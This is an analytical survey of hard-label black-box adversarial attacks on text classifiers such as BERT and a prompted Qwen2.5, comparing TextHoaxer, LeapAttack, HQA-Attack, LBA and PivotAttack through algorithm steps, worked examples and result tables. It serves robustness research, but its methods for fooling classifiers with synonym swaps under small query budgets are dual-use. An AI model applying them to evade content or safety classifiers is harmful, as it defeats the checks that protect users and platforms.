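Despite this noise, the approach has advantages over a genetic search. HLBB can use 51 queries to choose a single word, while TextHoaxer proposes a word for every position in one draw, using the geometry of the embedding space to choose the words without any queries. It also keeps only one text, which avoids the extra queries that a population requires.

Each finished probe also gives the attacker a graded result. Two misclassified probes can differ in similarity by 0.01 or by 0.3, and the size of the update reflects this difference, which Sign-OPT ignores. Weak estimates can also add up, because P carries over from one iteration to the next. With a decay of 6% per step, P is a weighted sum of roughly the last 17 updates, plus whatever remains of the starting text.

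These advantages don't depend on the random vectors matching real words, but Ye, Chen and colleagues later objected that these virtual directions may map to only some of the candidates.

### Tests against HLBB

Ye, Miao and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of eight datasets with a budget of 1,000 queries. Five of the datasets are for text classification, and on these they attacked BERT, a convolutional network and a recurrent network. The other three are for natural language inference, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, and on these they attacked only BERT. All attacks used the same random initialisation, which reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews (MR) to 1.0%. The table gives the results for BERT.

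| Dataset | Similarity, HLBB | Similarity, TextHoaxer | Perturbation rate, HLBB | Perturbation rate, TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 62.5% | 67.3% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| AG (news) | 60.5% | 63.2% | 17.8% | 15.8% |
| Yahoo (questions and answers) | 68.7% | 70.2% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 71.9% | 73.8% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 83.2% | 84.7% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
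| SNLI (inference) | 35.9% | 38.7% | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| MNLI (inference) | 49.6% | 52.9% | 14.5% | 12.7% |
| mMNLI (inference) | 50.7% | 54.4% | 14.3% | 12.5% |

TextHoaxer also did better on both measures in all ten comparisons on the other two classifiers, improving similarity by 0.9 to 4.2 percentage points. When attacking the recurrent network on long film reviews, it outperformed HLBB at budgets of 100, 400 and 700 queries too. However, people who compared the altered texts for similarity gave the two attacks the same rank.

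The consistency of these results is more impressive than their size. On short film reviews, TextHoaxer changed 18% fewer words than HLBB, or about half a word in a 20-word review. On long film reviews, it changed 7% fewer. The smaller relative advantage is consistent with iterations needing more queries as texts get longer, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

HLBB is also a weak baseline at this budget, which is well below what it needs to converge. TextBugger, a score-based attack given only labels in these tests, reached a similarity of 61.7% on short film reviews and 60.6% on news, almost the same as HLBB. Beating HLBB at 1,000 queries therefore shows that using a population is inefficient when queries are limited, but not that the estimated gradient is useful. Ye, Miao and colleagues don't report the test needed to show that, which would compare TextHoaxer with a version that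 draws the same random probes, keeps the best one and never updates P by the estimated gradient.

### Later tests at smaller budgets

Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with 500 texts per dataset. Against BERT, TextHoaxer beat HLBB on similarity and perturbation rate on all four datasets at all three query budgets. On short film reviews, TextHoaxer changed 21.6% of the words with 50 queries, compared with 31.0% for HLBB. With 150 queries, TextHoaxer changed 15.8% and HLBB changed 24.1%. On Yelp reviews with 200 queries, TextHoaxer changed 17.2% of the words, half as many as HLBB.

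The ranking is the same in these tests, but the size of the advantage differs. At 1,000 queries on long film reviews, Guo and colleagues found that HLBB changed 18.8% of the words and TextHoaxer 8.8%, compared with 5.6% and 5.2% in the original experiments. Their query budget includes initialisation, which may explain part of the difference. The similarity scores aren't comparable across the two papers, because Guo and colleagues report higher similarity for texts with more changed words.

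Liang and colleagues also measured how often each attack succeeded within 100 queries. The attacks no longer share one success rate, which suggests that a misclassified text counted as a success only if few enough of its words had changed. On the two datasets of short texts, film reviews and single sentences from film reviews, TextHoaxer had the higher success rate in 14 of 16 comparisons across eight classifiers. On the three datasets of longer texts, HLBB had the higher rate in 17 of 24. Against BERT, for example, TextHoaxer succeeded on 37.0% of short film reviews and HLBB on 36.6%, but on Yahoo questions TextHoaxer succeeded on 29.6% and HLBB on 35.0%.

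Many of these differences are only a point or two, so single comparisons mean little. The split by length fits the number of queries TextHoaxer needs per iteration. With 100 queries and a 150-word text, an attacker who inserts words one by one may complete only one or two probes. However, Liang and colleagues describe TextHoaxer as a greedy method that ranks positions and tests whether a substitution is worthwhile before making it. That doesn't match the published algorithm, and their implementation may also differ from it, which is a reason for caution.

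### HyGloadAttack

*HyGloadAttack* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) kept the perturbation matrix and combined it with a more direct search over words. According to lecture slides by 郑 (2024), *文本分类硬标签黑盒模型的对抗样本生成方法研究*, the attack starts by replacing words globally, uses a perturbation matrix to find misclassified texts near that starting point, and then picks the synonyms that give the highest similarity while keeping the text misclassified. Liang and colleagues likewise describe a hybrid of gradient-based search in the embedding space and word exchange, in which the global start is meant to keep the search from getting stuck in a poor region.

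HyGloadAttack uses the matrix only to find a promising neighbourhood, then chooses the final words by the actual similarity of the resulting texts. This addresses a weakness of TextHoaxer, whose choice of word depends entirely on where a noisy row lands.

In the 100-query tests by Liang and colleagues, HyGloadAttack had a higher success rate than TextHoaxer in 37 of 40 combinations of classifier and dataset. Against BERT, it succeeded on 41.3% of short film reviews and 9.7% of Yelp reviews, compared with 37.0% and 5.8% for TextHoaxer. All three exceptions involved Qwen2.5, a language model that classified the texts from a prompt without further training. HyGloadAttack differs from TextHoaxer in both the starting text and the way of choosing words, so these figures don't establish that better use of the gradient caused the improvement.

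## Estimating with real candidate words

LeapAttack appeared a few months after TextHoaxer and also estimates a gradient in the embedding space, but every probe is a real candidate word. Ye, Chen and colleagues took its gradient estimator from HopSkipJumpAttack, but they search for the boundary by restoring original words instead of using binary search. All four people who wrote *TextHoaxer* also worked on LeapAttack, so they are criticizing their own earlier method when they argue against virtual directions.

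### The case for candidate directions

Ye, Chen and colleagues argue that virtual directions may map to only some of the candidates, which would keep the attacker from using the whole region of embedding space the candidates span. They add that a continuous gradient may be meaningless in text if it matches no candidate. They therefore probe with real substitutions, in which the attacker replaces one word of the current text with a candidate and submits the result. The attacker then estimates the gradient using the candidate direction, which is the difference vector from the current word to that candidate.

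This removes two sources of noise in TextHoaxer. TextHoaxer scores a decoded text but updates the matrix with the random vector from before decoding, which may point in a different direction. In LeapAttack, the vector describes exactly the change the attacker submitted. Each LeapAttack probe also changes a single position, so its label reflects only that position, whereas TextHoaxer applies one difference in similarity to every row.

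With the full candidate set, any candidate can be drawn, but each estimate uses only five of about 50 words. After ten iterations at the same position, a given candidate still has a 35% chance of never having been a probe.

The two attacks also estimate different gradients. TextHoaxer estimates a gradient of semantic similarity. LeapAttack, like HopSkipJumpAttack, estimates a gradient of the classifier's margin, so following it moves the text deeper into the misclassified region. This estimate doesn't take similarity into account, so following it can improve similarity only indirectly. If one replacement pushes the text well past the decision boundary, the attacker may be able to restore another word. When only one changed word is left, there is no other word to restore, and a stronger replacement may be a worse synonym. In one published result, LeapAttack turns a restaurant review from positive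 to negative by replacing "delicious" with "loverly".

### One iteration

The attacker starts from a misclassified text, which random initialisation supplies in the first iteration.

1. The attacker restores original words to approach the boundary, using the procedure of Maheshwary and colleagues.
2. At each position that is still changed, the attacker draws a word from the candidate set, puts it in place of the current word and submits the text. The result μ is +1 if the text stays misclassified and −1 if the original label returns. The attacker does this k = 5 times per position.
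3. For each of these positions, the attacker computes g = (1/(k − 1)) Σ (μₗ − μ̄) dₗ, where dₗ is the difference vector from the current word to the l-th probe and μ̄ is the mean of the k results.
4. The attacker compares g with the difference vectors to all the candidates, including those not probed, and picks the candidate with the highest cosine. If g is zero, the current word stays.
5. Starting from the original text, the attacker inserts the chosen words one at a time and stops as soon as the label changes.

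After 100 iterations the attacker keeps the misclassified text with the highest similarity to the original.

Choosing by cosine depends only on a candidate's direction, not its distance. Step 5 can also fail, because the attacker picks each word separately and the chosen words may not change the label when combined. The published algorithm has no rule for that case.

### What the estimator computes

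The formula in step 3 reduces to something simpler. Suppose that p of the k probes stay misclassified. The mean result is then μ̄ = (2p − k)/k, which gives each successful probe the weight

1 − μ̄ = 2(k − p)/k

and each failed probe the weight

−1 − μ̄ = −2p/k

There are p weights of the first size and k − p of the second, so they add up to zero. Each difference vector is a probe's vector minus the current word's vector, and because the weights add up to zero, the current word's vector cancels. What remains is

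g = [2p(k − p) / (k(k − 1))] · (mean vector of the successful probes − mean vector of the failed probes)

The factor in front changes only the length of g, which doesn't affect the cosine. LeapAttack's gradient therefore points from the centre of the words that failed to the centre of the words that worked.

A two-dimensional example with invented coordinates and labels shows the calculation. The text is "It's weird, wonderful, and not definitely for kids", where "definitely" has replaced "necessarily".

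| Word | Position | Result | Difference vector | Cosine with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| definitely (current word) | (2, 1) | misclassified | (0, 0) | none |
| surely | (4, 1) | +1 | (2, 0) | 0.71 |
| certainly | (3, 3) | +1 | (1, 2) | 0.95 |
| clearly | (2, 2) | +1 | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
| inevitably | (0, 1) | −1 | (−2, 0) | −0.71 |
| automatically | (2, −1) | −1 | (0, −2) | −0.71 |
| undoubtedly (not probed) | (5, 4) | unknown | (3, 3) | 1.00 |
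| necessarily (original word) | (1, 0) | original label | (−1, −1) | −1.00 |

Three of five probes succeed, so μ̄ = 0.2 and the weights are 0.8 for each success and −1.2 for each failure. The weighted difference vectors add up to (4.8, 4.8), and dividing by 4 gives g = (1.2, 1.2). The shortcut gives the same answer by subtracting the centre of the failures, (1, 0), from the centre of the successes, (3, 2), and multiplying the result, (2, 2), by 12/20 = 0.6.

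The attacker picks "undoubtedly", an untested word farther from "necessarily" than any other in the table. "Clearly" also works and is much closer to the original, but the estimate has no term that favours it. Real cases won't all be this extreme, but the original word usually fails at a position that has survived restoring. If its close neighbours tend to fail too, the estimated direction will point away from it.

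Ye, Chen and colleagues divide by k − 1 to make the estimator unbiased, following Chen and colleagues. The proof for images assumes that the probes spread evenly in all directions and that the steps are vanishingly small, and candidate words satisfy neither condition. For candidate words, the formula gives an unbiased estimate of the covariance between a word's vector and its result across the candidate set. If the margin changes linearly over the set and the candidates follow a roughly normal distribution, that covariance is proportional to Cr, where r is the true gradient and C is the covariance matrix of the candidate vectors. The estimate is therefore biased towards the directions in which the candidates differ most. An attacker could compute C from the word vectors without any queries and correct for this, but LeapAttack doesn't.

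Subtracting μ̄ also matters more in text than in images. Random steps around an image average out to zero, so the subtraction mainly reduces noise. Candidate directions instead average to a vector from the current word to the middle of its candidate set, so without the subtraction, five successful probes would produce an estimate pointing roughly towards that middle, whatever the classifier's gradient was.

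### How much five labels can reveal

The vector between the centres of two groups of words lies in the space spanned by the differences between those words. With k probes, that space has at most k − 1 dimensions, so an estimate from five probes lies in a subspace of at most four dimensions within the 300-dimensional space.

If all the probes give the same result, one of the groups is empty and g is zero. The table shows how often this happens if each probe succeeds independently with the same probability.

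| Chance that a probe stays misclassified | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 6% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 59% | 48% | 35% |

The figures for 0.1 and 0.3 match those for 0.9 and 0.7. At 0.9, the attacker usually uses five queries on a word and then leaves it unchanged, even though all five probes may have worked and one of them may be a better synonym.

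The attacker could avoid these zeros without extra queries by adding the current word and the original word to the sample. The current word is a known success, and restoring has usually shown that the original word fails, so neither group would be empty. This would not make the estimate accurate, because with no other evidence it would point from the original word to the current one.

Limiting the probes to real candidates should still make them more informative, at least in principle. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, studied the same estimator for images with the probes confined to a subspace of n dimensions. They proved that, for B probes at right angles to one another and small steps, the expected cosine with the true gradient approaches

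c · ρ · √(B/n)

where ρ is the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace as a share of its full length, and c is a constant between 2/π and 1, about 0.8 in high dimensions. A randomly chosen subspace gains nothing, because ρ shrinks as fast as √(B/n) grows. The subspace has to hold more than its share of the gradient. In one of their image experiments, a sixteenth of the dimensions held half of the gradient's length, which doubles the cosine.

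For the part of the gradient that affects the ranking of 50 candidates, ρ is 1. Five probes then give a cosine of about 0.8 × √(5/50) = 0.25, compared with 0.10 for five random probes in 300 dimensions. This difference is the best argument for using candidate directions when the query budget is small.

The 0.25 largely reflects probes that have already succeeded. Suppose the candidates are spread evenly and independently over the 300 dimensions, and three of five probes succeed. Each successful probe helps determine the centre that g points to, so its cosine with g is about 0.26. The cosines of the 45 untested candidates scatter around a common value close to zero, and the highest is typically only about 0.09. The attacker therefore almost always picks a word that has already worked. The estimate contains almost no information about the untested words, and picking a successful probe at random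 would do about as well.

Real candidates form clusters, such as words that share one sense of the original. If the classifier treats the words in a cluster alike, an attacker can learn something about the untested ones from the labels of a few. The value of LeapAttack's gradient depends on how often that happens. An attacker could check this for one word by testing all 50 candidates, but would then know every label and wouldn't need a gradient.

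### Query cost

An iteration that starts with m changed words uses m queries to test them one by one, and up to one more for each harmless restoration. It then uses k queries to probe each word that remains changed, and between one query in total and one per remaining word to build the new text. With three changed words, none of them harmless to restore, and k = 5, the total is 3 + 15 + (1 to 3), or 19 to 21 queries, and the 15 probes make up at least 70% of it.

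The first iteration takes more queries than later ones because initialisation leaves so many words changed. In a 20-word film review, initialisation changes about eight words, which takes at least eight queries. If the attacker then restores five of them, the first iteration takes 29 to 31 queries. With a budget of 50, this leaves 11 to 13 queries after initialisation and one full iteration, too few for another iteration with three changed words.

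For longer texts, a small budget may not cover the first estimate. Against a convolutional network, initialisation changed 39% of the words in Yelp reviews, or about 59 words in a review of 152. Making those changes takes at least 59 queries, and testing them takes another 59. If the attacker then restores 45 of the words at one query each, it has used at least 163 queries before the first probe. The remaining 14 words need 70 probes, but a budget of 200 queries leaves at most 37.

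In tests by Guo and colleagues against BERT, LeapAttack still changed 23.0% of the words in Yelp reviews after 200 queries, about 35 words per review. This fell to 17.0% after 400 queries and 12.6% after 600. Many of the changes left at 200 queries are probably words that the attacker had not yet tried to restore, so results at this budget depend very little on the gradient.

Ye, Chen and colleagues found that, with no limit on queries, LeapAttack converged against BERT after 750 queries on short film reviews, 2,572 on news and 2,908 on Yelp reviews. HLBB needed 2.5 to 3.6 times as many. LeapAttack also ended with higher similarity and fewer changed words than HLBB in all 15 text classification comparisons.

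### Removing one step at a time

To find out which steps matter, Ye, Chen and colleagues attacked the convolutional network with two reduced versions of LeapAttack. One skips restoring words and estimates the gradient at the current text. The other restores words but picks a replacement at random instead of using the gradient. Each cell gives the similarity, then the perturbation rate, both in per cent.

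| Dataset | Initialisation only | Without restoring | Random replacement | Full LeapAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 18.0 / 38.9 | 63.5 / 12.9 | 62.2 / 13.0 | 68.6 / 10.7 |
| AG (news) | 30.4 / 43.9 | 69.9 / 15.5 | 70.5 / 13.3 | 78.9 / 9.0 |
| Yahoo (questions and answers) | 27.5 / 32.8 | 68.4 / 10.9 | 71.9 / 8.4 | 78.2 / 5.6 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 17.3 / 39.0 | 59.4 / 18.3 | 78.3 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 5.8 |
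| IMDB (long film reviews) | 34.2 / 31.3 | 69.1 / 13.6 | 89.1 / 4.5 | 92.9 / 2.9 |

Both steps help on every dataset. On news, random replacement lowers similarity from 78.9% to 70.5%, and skipping restoration lowers it to 69.9%. Restoration matters much more in long texts. On Yelp reviews, skipping it lowers similarity by 26.8 points, compared with 7.9 points for replacing words at random instead of using the gradient.

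Ye, Chen and colleagues attribute the worse results without restoration to inaccurate gradients far from the boundary. Those gradients may contribute, but restoring words also lowers the perturbation rate directly, with or without a gradient, and this test can't separate the two effects.

The comparison with random replacement has a similar weakness. A random candidate may bring back the original label, while there is usually some evidence that LeapAttack's choice will keep the text misclassified. The gain could come from a well-estimated direction or merely from avoiding words that restore the original label. Random replacement also needs no probes. With three changed words, it would use four to six queries per iteration instead of about 20, so it could run three to five times as many iterations with the same number of queries. Ye, Chen and colleagues don't report how many queries each version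 used.

Two experiments in *HQA-Attack* help separate these explanations. Both used the same convolutional network and a budget of 1,000 queries. In the first, Liu and colleagues kept LeapAttack's gradient but replaced its restoring step with their improved one, which recomputes the order after every restored word. In the second, they used the improved step in their own attack and replaced each remaining word with a random candidate that keeps the text misclassified. Each cell again gives similarity and perturbation rate.

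| Dataset | LeapAttack | LeapAttack, improved restoring | Random working candidate, improved restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 63.2 / 14.0 | 65.3 / 13.8 | 74.2 / 11.7 |
| AG | 72.0 / 12.8 | 74.8 / 12.0 | 79.3 / 11.3 |
| Yahoo | 74.3 / 7.8 | 74.6 / 7.6 | 79.7 / 7.4 |
| Yelp | 80.1 / 8.8 | 81.5 / 8.1 | 85.2 / 7.9 |
| IMDB | 89.7 / 3.9 | 90.8 / 3.8 | 92.2 / 3.9 |

Picking any candidate that works gave higher similarity than LeapAttack's gradient on all five datasets, and fewer changed words on four. The two attacks also differ in other ways, such as the order in which they visit words, so the gap doesn't measure the gradient's value alone. But we would expect this result if the probes mainly help by finding a working word. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *SSPAttack*, also sampled candidates without estimating a gradient. They reached 82.8% similarity on news against a convolutional network, compared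 with 78.9% for LeapAttack in its original tests.

### More probes per word

If the direction of the gradient matters, a more accurate estimate of it should give better adversarial texts. Ye, Chen and colleagues varied the number of probes per word from 3 to 10 when attacking a recurrent network. Each table cell gives similarity and perturbation rate.

| k | MR | AG | Yahoo | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
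| 3 | 67.9 / 10.8 | 71.8 / 11.0 | 69.6 / 5.7 | 85.2 / 5.3 | 91.5 / 2.7 |
| 5 | 68.1 / 11.0 | 71.8 / 11.2 | 69.6 / 6.0 | 84.9 / 5.5 | 91.3 / 2.7 |
| 7 | 68.0 / 11.1 | 71.7 / 11.4 | 69.8 / 5.8 | 85.2 / 5.5 | 91.4 / 2.8 |
| 10 | 68.7 / 10.9 | 71.3 / 11.6 | 69.6 / 6.0 | 84.9 / 5.5 | 91.4 / 2.8 |

Similarity varies by less than a point on every dataset, and the perturbation rate is slightly higher with ten probes than with three on all five. Ye, Chen and colleagues read this as a sign that the design is stable, but it also raises doubts about the idea behind the attack. Under the formula of Li and colleagues with 50 dimensions, going from three probes to ten raises the estimate's cosine with the relevant part of the gradient from about 0.20 to 0.36 and makes an estimate of zero much rarer, yet the results show no corresponding improvement.

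What this result implies about the gradient estimate depends on whether the runs had equal iterations or equal queries. If every run had 100 iterations, using ten probes instead of three more than doubled the queries per iteration without improving the result. If every run had the same number of queries, the better estimates only made up for the lost iterations. Better estimates might also speed up the attack without improving its final result, because the attacker keeps the best of up to 100 texts and, over a long run, can find a good one even with worse estimates. The reported results don't include small query budgets, where speed would matter most.

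In either case, the results don't justify using more than three probes. With three changed words, going from five probes to three saves six queries per iteration, about 30% of the total. Testing fewer than three probes, or comparing the gradient with a successful probe chosen at random from the same five, would have been more informative.

Liu and colleagues attribute LeapAttack's unnecessary queries to inaccurate gradient estimates, but if inaccuracy were the main problem, more probes should have helped. Their own HQA-Attack estimates a direction from similarity scores, which takes no queries, yet it also gained little from more samples. Raising the number of sampled words from 5 to 15 against a recurrent network increased similarity on news only from 75.5% to 75.7%.

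## Attacks that spend no queries on a gradient

In a typical iteration, LeapAttack uses about 15 of its 20 queries to estimate a direction. Several later attacks drop these queries. The argument is that an attacker with few queries can get more out of each label by checking a text that could be the final result or by finding out which words the classifier depends on.

Checking finished texts works well because a sentence encoder can score all 50 candidates for a word without a query, so the attacker only needs queries to find out whether each resulting text is misclassified. One query settles that for one candidate, and if the text is misclassified, the attacker can keep it. In a gradient estimate, the same label provides only indirect evidence about candidates the attacker hasn't tried, and five such labels provide very little.

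Finding the important words involves fewer unknowns than estimating a gradient, with one per word instead of 300. For a 20-word review, that means 20 unknowns instead of the 6,000 in its perturbation matrix. With 20 labels and a flat boundary, the earlier formula for independent random vectors gives a cosine of 0.63 for 20 unknowns and 0.05 for 6,000. The 0.63 is optimistic, because an unaltered text usually lies some way from the boundary, where most small changes leave the label the same. Knowing the important words also narrows the search. With 50 replacements per word, there are 475,000 ways to change two words of the review, but only 2,500 once the attacker knows which two to change.

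### HQA-Attack

HQA-Attack (Liu et al., NeurIPS 2023) still computes a direction in the embedding space, but without using queries. After random initialisation, each iteration has six steps.

1. The attacker restores original words, recomputing the order after each one.
2. The attacker draws a random order in which to visit the words that are still changed. A word whose replacement lies at cosine distance d from the original gets the weight 2 − d, so closer replacements tend to come first. The effect is slight, with a weight of 1.9 for a cosine of 0.9 and 1.5 for a cosine of 0.5.
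3. For each changed word, the attacker submits r = 5 random candidates. The one that gives the highest similarity while keeping the text misclassified becomes the transition word.
4. The attacker samples k = 5 neighbours of the transition word and computes the similarity sⱼ that each would give. With s as the similarity for the transition word, the direction is u = Σ αⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the difference vector from the transition word to the j-th neighbour and αⱼ = (sⱼ − s) / Σ|sₗ − s|.
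5. Among the original word's candidates that keep the text misclassified, the attacker picks the one whose difference vector from the transition word has the highest cosine with u.
6. Starting from the original text, the attacker inserts the chosen words one at a time until the label changes. If all of them together don't change it, the attacker adds words from the previous text.

Take the review with "definitely" again, using the invented labels and coordinates from the LeapAttack example. "Surely", "certainly" and "clearly" keep the text misclassified, while "inevitably" and "automatically" don't. If "clearly", at (2, 2), gives the highest similarity of the three that work, say 0.84, it becomes the transition word. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the attacker samples only two neighbours: "plainly" at (1, 2), with a similarity of 0.87, and "obviously" at (2, 3), with 0.83. The changes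 in similarity are +0.03 and −0.01, so the weights are 0.75 and −0.25, and

u = 0.75 × (−1, 0) − 0.25 × (0, 1) = (−0.75, −0.25)

"Inevitably" lies almost exactly in this direction, but the attacker knows it fails. "Plainly" is the next closest, and the attacker chooses it if it is a candidate for "necessarily" and keeps the text misclassified.

This direction points roughly towards "necessarily", the original word, because HQA-Attack looks for words that raise similarity. LeapAttack's estimate pointed away from it.

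The attacker may not need the direction. Computing similarity takes no queries, so the attacker could compute it for all 50 candidates, discard those that score below the current word, and submit the rest in descending order of similarity. The first one to keep the text misclassified would be the best replacement at that position. Liu and colleagues reject a search through the whole candidate set because it could take too many queries, but step 5 could take just as many in the worst case.

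#### Query cost

According to Liu and colleagues, the word search takes up to r + C queries per changed word, where C is the size of the candidate set. With r = 5 and C = 50, the maximum is 55 and the minimum is 6, which is enough if the first choice in step 5 works. With three changed words, none of which can be restored harmlessly, an iteration takes 22 to 171 queries, made up of 3 for restoring, 18 to 165 for the word search and 1 to 3 for building the new text. A LeapAttack iteration takes 19 to 21, so removing the gradient queries doesn't reduce the number of queries per iteration. The extra queries confirm that each chosen word works.

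With a budget of 50 queries for a 20-word review, an attacker who changes eight words during initialisation and restores five uses at least 35 queries on initialisation and one iteration. That leaves at most 15 queries, which is too few for a second iteration with three changed words.

A smaller r would help slightly. Against a recurrent network, raising r from 3 to 9 increased similarity on news only from 75.3% to 75.7%, and the perturbation rate rose from 11.3% to 11.7%.

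#### Results and ablation

With 1,000 queries against BERT, HQA-Attack had 4.5 to 10.6 points higher similarity than the better gradient attack on each of the five classification datasets, and its perturbation rate was 0.8 to 4.8 points lower. It also had the highest similarity against the newer models T5 and DeBERTa, although for both models it changed more words than TextHoaxer on Yahoo questions. On Google's language service, with 350 queries, its similarity was 81.8%, compared with 76.1% for TextHoaxer. The two attacks changed almost the same share of words (7.1% and 7.2%), so the gain came from choosing closer synonyms.

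To see which steps matter, Liu and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the attack on a convolutional network. One uses a random working candidate instead of steps 3 to 5, and is the version the previous section compared with LeapAttack. The other skips restoring. The table shows the full attack's scores and how many percentage points worse each reduced version did.

| Dataset | Full attack, similarity / perturbation rate | Random choice: similarity lost / extra words changed | No restoring: similarity lost / extra words changed |
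|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 75.1 / 11.2 | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 1.4 |
| AG (news) | 82.7 / 8.8 | 3.4 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 7.7 |
| Yahoo (questions and answers) | 82.4 / 6.1 | 2.7 / 1.3 | 9.3 / 9.9 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 87.8 / 6.3 | 2.6 / 1.6 | 16.2 / 13.0 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 93.1 / 3.3 | 0.9 / 0.6 | 20.2 / 13.9 |

Together, the transition word and the direction add 0.9 to 3.4 points of similarity. The random version beat both LeapAttack and TextHoaxer on similarity on all five datasets. This is good evidence for using labels to check finished texts, at least with 1,000 queries, which allow many attempts.

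HQA-Attack does much worse with few queries. When Guo and colleagues tested it against BERT, it changed more words than TextHoaxer on all four datasets at the smallest budgets. Liu and colleagues had found it ahead at every budget from 100 queries upwards. The two results conflict for news, where the smallest budget Guo and colleagues tested was 100 queries. One possible reason is that they include initialisation in the budget.

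### LBA

Guo and colleagues object that most attacks settle one position before moving to the next, and so never try some combinations of positions. Their attack, LBA, instead samples combinations with an adapted form of Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method for drawing from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. Metropolis–Hastings proposes a random change, then accepts or rejects it based on how the new state compares with the old one.

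The attacker begins with random initialisation, restores some original words and lists the positions that are still changed. To propose a new text, the attacker picks a position from the list at random and inserts a random candidate. The proposal x′ then has to pass a test against the current text x*, based on the ratio

α = min(1, π(x′) g(x* | x′) / (π(x*) g(x′ | x*)))

Here π measures how promising a text is, and g is a correction based on semantic similarity. The attacker compares α with a random number and submits x′ only if α is larger, so rejected proposals use no queries. An accepted proposal becomes the current text, and if it is misclassified, the attacker tries to restore more original words. The attacker can later replace a word it has restored.

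The score π is the product of two parts, quality and aggressiveness. Quality is a weighted sum of semantic similarity (weight 0.25), the reduction in changed words since initialisation (0.50), grammar (0.15) and perplexity (0.10), which measures how unlikely the text is under a language model. The attacker can compute all four without the target classifier. Aggressiveness depends on past labels. For each position, the attacker counts the misclassified texts in which that position was changed, then applies a softmax to the counts, which makes a position's score proportional to e raised to its count. A position with three more successes than another scores about 20 times as high, so the search can concentrate on a few positions after a handful of labels.

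Two parts of the formula work backwards as printed, though the code may differ. Quality rises with perplexity, which rewards less fluent text, and the g terms reduce to exp(Sim(x, x*) − Sim(x, x′)), which makes the attacker less likely to accept a text that is closer to the original. The convergence guarantee that Guo and colleagues cite for Metropolis–Hastings has little bearing on LBA, because it concerns the long run, whereas LBA keeps changing π and may stop after 50 queries. LBA is better understood as a search heuristic that filters texts before submitting them.

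This filter seems to account for most of its advantage on short film reviews. Guo and colleagues tested each part of π on its own against BERT. They say the test used 100 queries, but the full attack's scores match those for 50 queries.

| Version | Perturbation rate | Similarity | Accepted texts that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 16.6% | 0.835 | 21.8% |
| Aggressiveness only | 19.6% | 0.828 | 30.6% |
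| Both | 14.0% | 0.848 | 28.8% |

TextHoaxer changed 21.6% of the words, and LBA changed about 7.5 percentage points fewer. A version of LBA that ignores past labels still changed about 5 points fewer than TextHoaxer. Learning which positions matter adds the other 2.5 points by making each query more likely to succeed. Part of LBA's lead may also come from restoring words after each success, but this test doesn't isolate that effect.

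The next table gives perturbation rates against BERT at the smallest and largest budgets for each dataset. "Best gradient" is the lower of the TextHoaxer and LeapAttack rates.

| Dataset | Queries | LBA | HQA-Attack | Best gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 14.0% | 25.2% | 21.6% |
| MR | 150 | 12.1% | 14.4% | 14.7% |
| AG | 100 | 14.3% | 33.7% | 25.4% |
| AG | 300 | 12.7% | 14.9% | 15.8% |
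| Yelp | 200 | 8.2% | 23.7% | 17.2% |
| Yelp | 600 | 6.6% | 12.9% | 11.3% |
| IMDB | 400 | 4.2% | 17.9% | 14.1% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 3.7% | 10.1% | 8.8% |

On every dataset, LBA changed fewer words at the smallest budget than the other attacks did at the largest. However, HQA-Attack with 150 queries reached a higher similarity on short film reviews (0.874) than LBA did with 50 (0.848). The gap in words changed narrows when the other attacks have enough queries to finish. With 1,000 queries against a recurrent network, LBA changed 1.9% of the words in long film reviews, HQA-Attack 2.2% and LeapAttack 2.7%. LBA's main advantage is therefore speed, especially on long texts, where other attacks use much of a small budget to restore words.

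### PivotAttack

PivotAttack, which Liang and colleagues published in July 2026, starts from the original text instead of a random misclassified one. The attacker first looks for a pivot set, the smallest group of words that holds the prediction in place, and then replaces those words. For a group S, the retention precision is

p_S = the probability that f(z) = f(x)

where z is a copy of the text that keeps every word in S and randomly replaces some of the others with a marker for an unknown word. The attacker wants the smallest S with p_S of at least 0.85.

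The search begins with five masked copies of the text. If the label almost never changes, the attacker gives up on the text and saves the remaining queries. Otherwise, the attacker estimates p_S for each word on its own, keeps the best one, and adds more words until the group passes the threshold. In one film review, "great" did not pass the threshold until the attacker added "character".

Estimating p_S for many groups with few queries is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the task is to find the best of several options by trying them out. Each group is an option, and each masked copy is one trial. Liang and colleagues use the KL-LUCB algorithm, which keeps an upper and a lower confidence limit for every group. It next queries the groups for which it is least certain whether they fall above or below the threshold.

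With 100 queries, the attacker may use up to 80 on this search. The attacker then replaces the pivot words with the candidates that keep the text most similar to the original. If queries remain, the attacker moves on to the other words in order of estimated retention precision.

Testing each single-word group five times would take 90 queries for an 18-word review and 665 for a 133-word Yelp review. With only 80 queries, the attacker must reuse masked copies for several groups or leave some groups untested. The algorithm also guarantees almost nothing at the published settings. The chosen group's retention precision, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is within 0.9 of the best available with a probability of at least 15%.

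The search tests whether a pivot set is sufficient to hold the prediction, but the attack needs to change the label, and replacing a pivot set doesn't necessarily do that. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "delightful", keeping either word may be enough for the label "positive". Each word is then a pivot set by itself, and replacing one leaves the other in place. The attacker can still succeed by replacing the next word in the ranking as well.

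The pivot set helps. With 100 queries against a recurrent network, replacing it with a random set lowered PivotAttack's success rate from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp reviews and from 50.6% to 46.0% on short film reviews. LeapAttack succeeded on 10.9% and 45.2%, so PivotAttack lost just over half of its lead on Yelp reviews and almost all of it on short film reviews. Some of the lead also comes from an adjustable cap on the share of changed words. With the cap fixed at 10%, PivotAttack's success rate fell to 14.4% and 47.2%.

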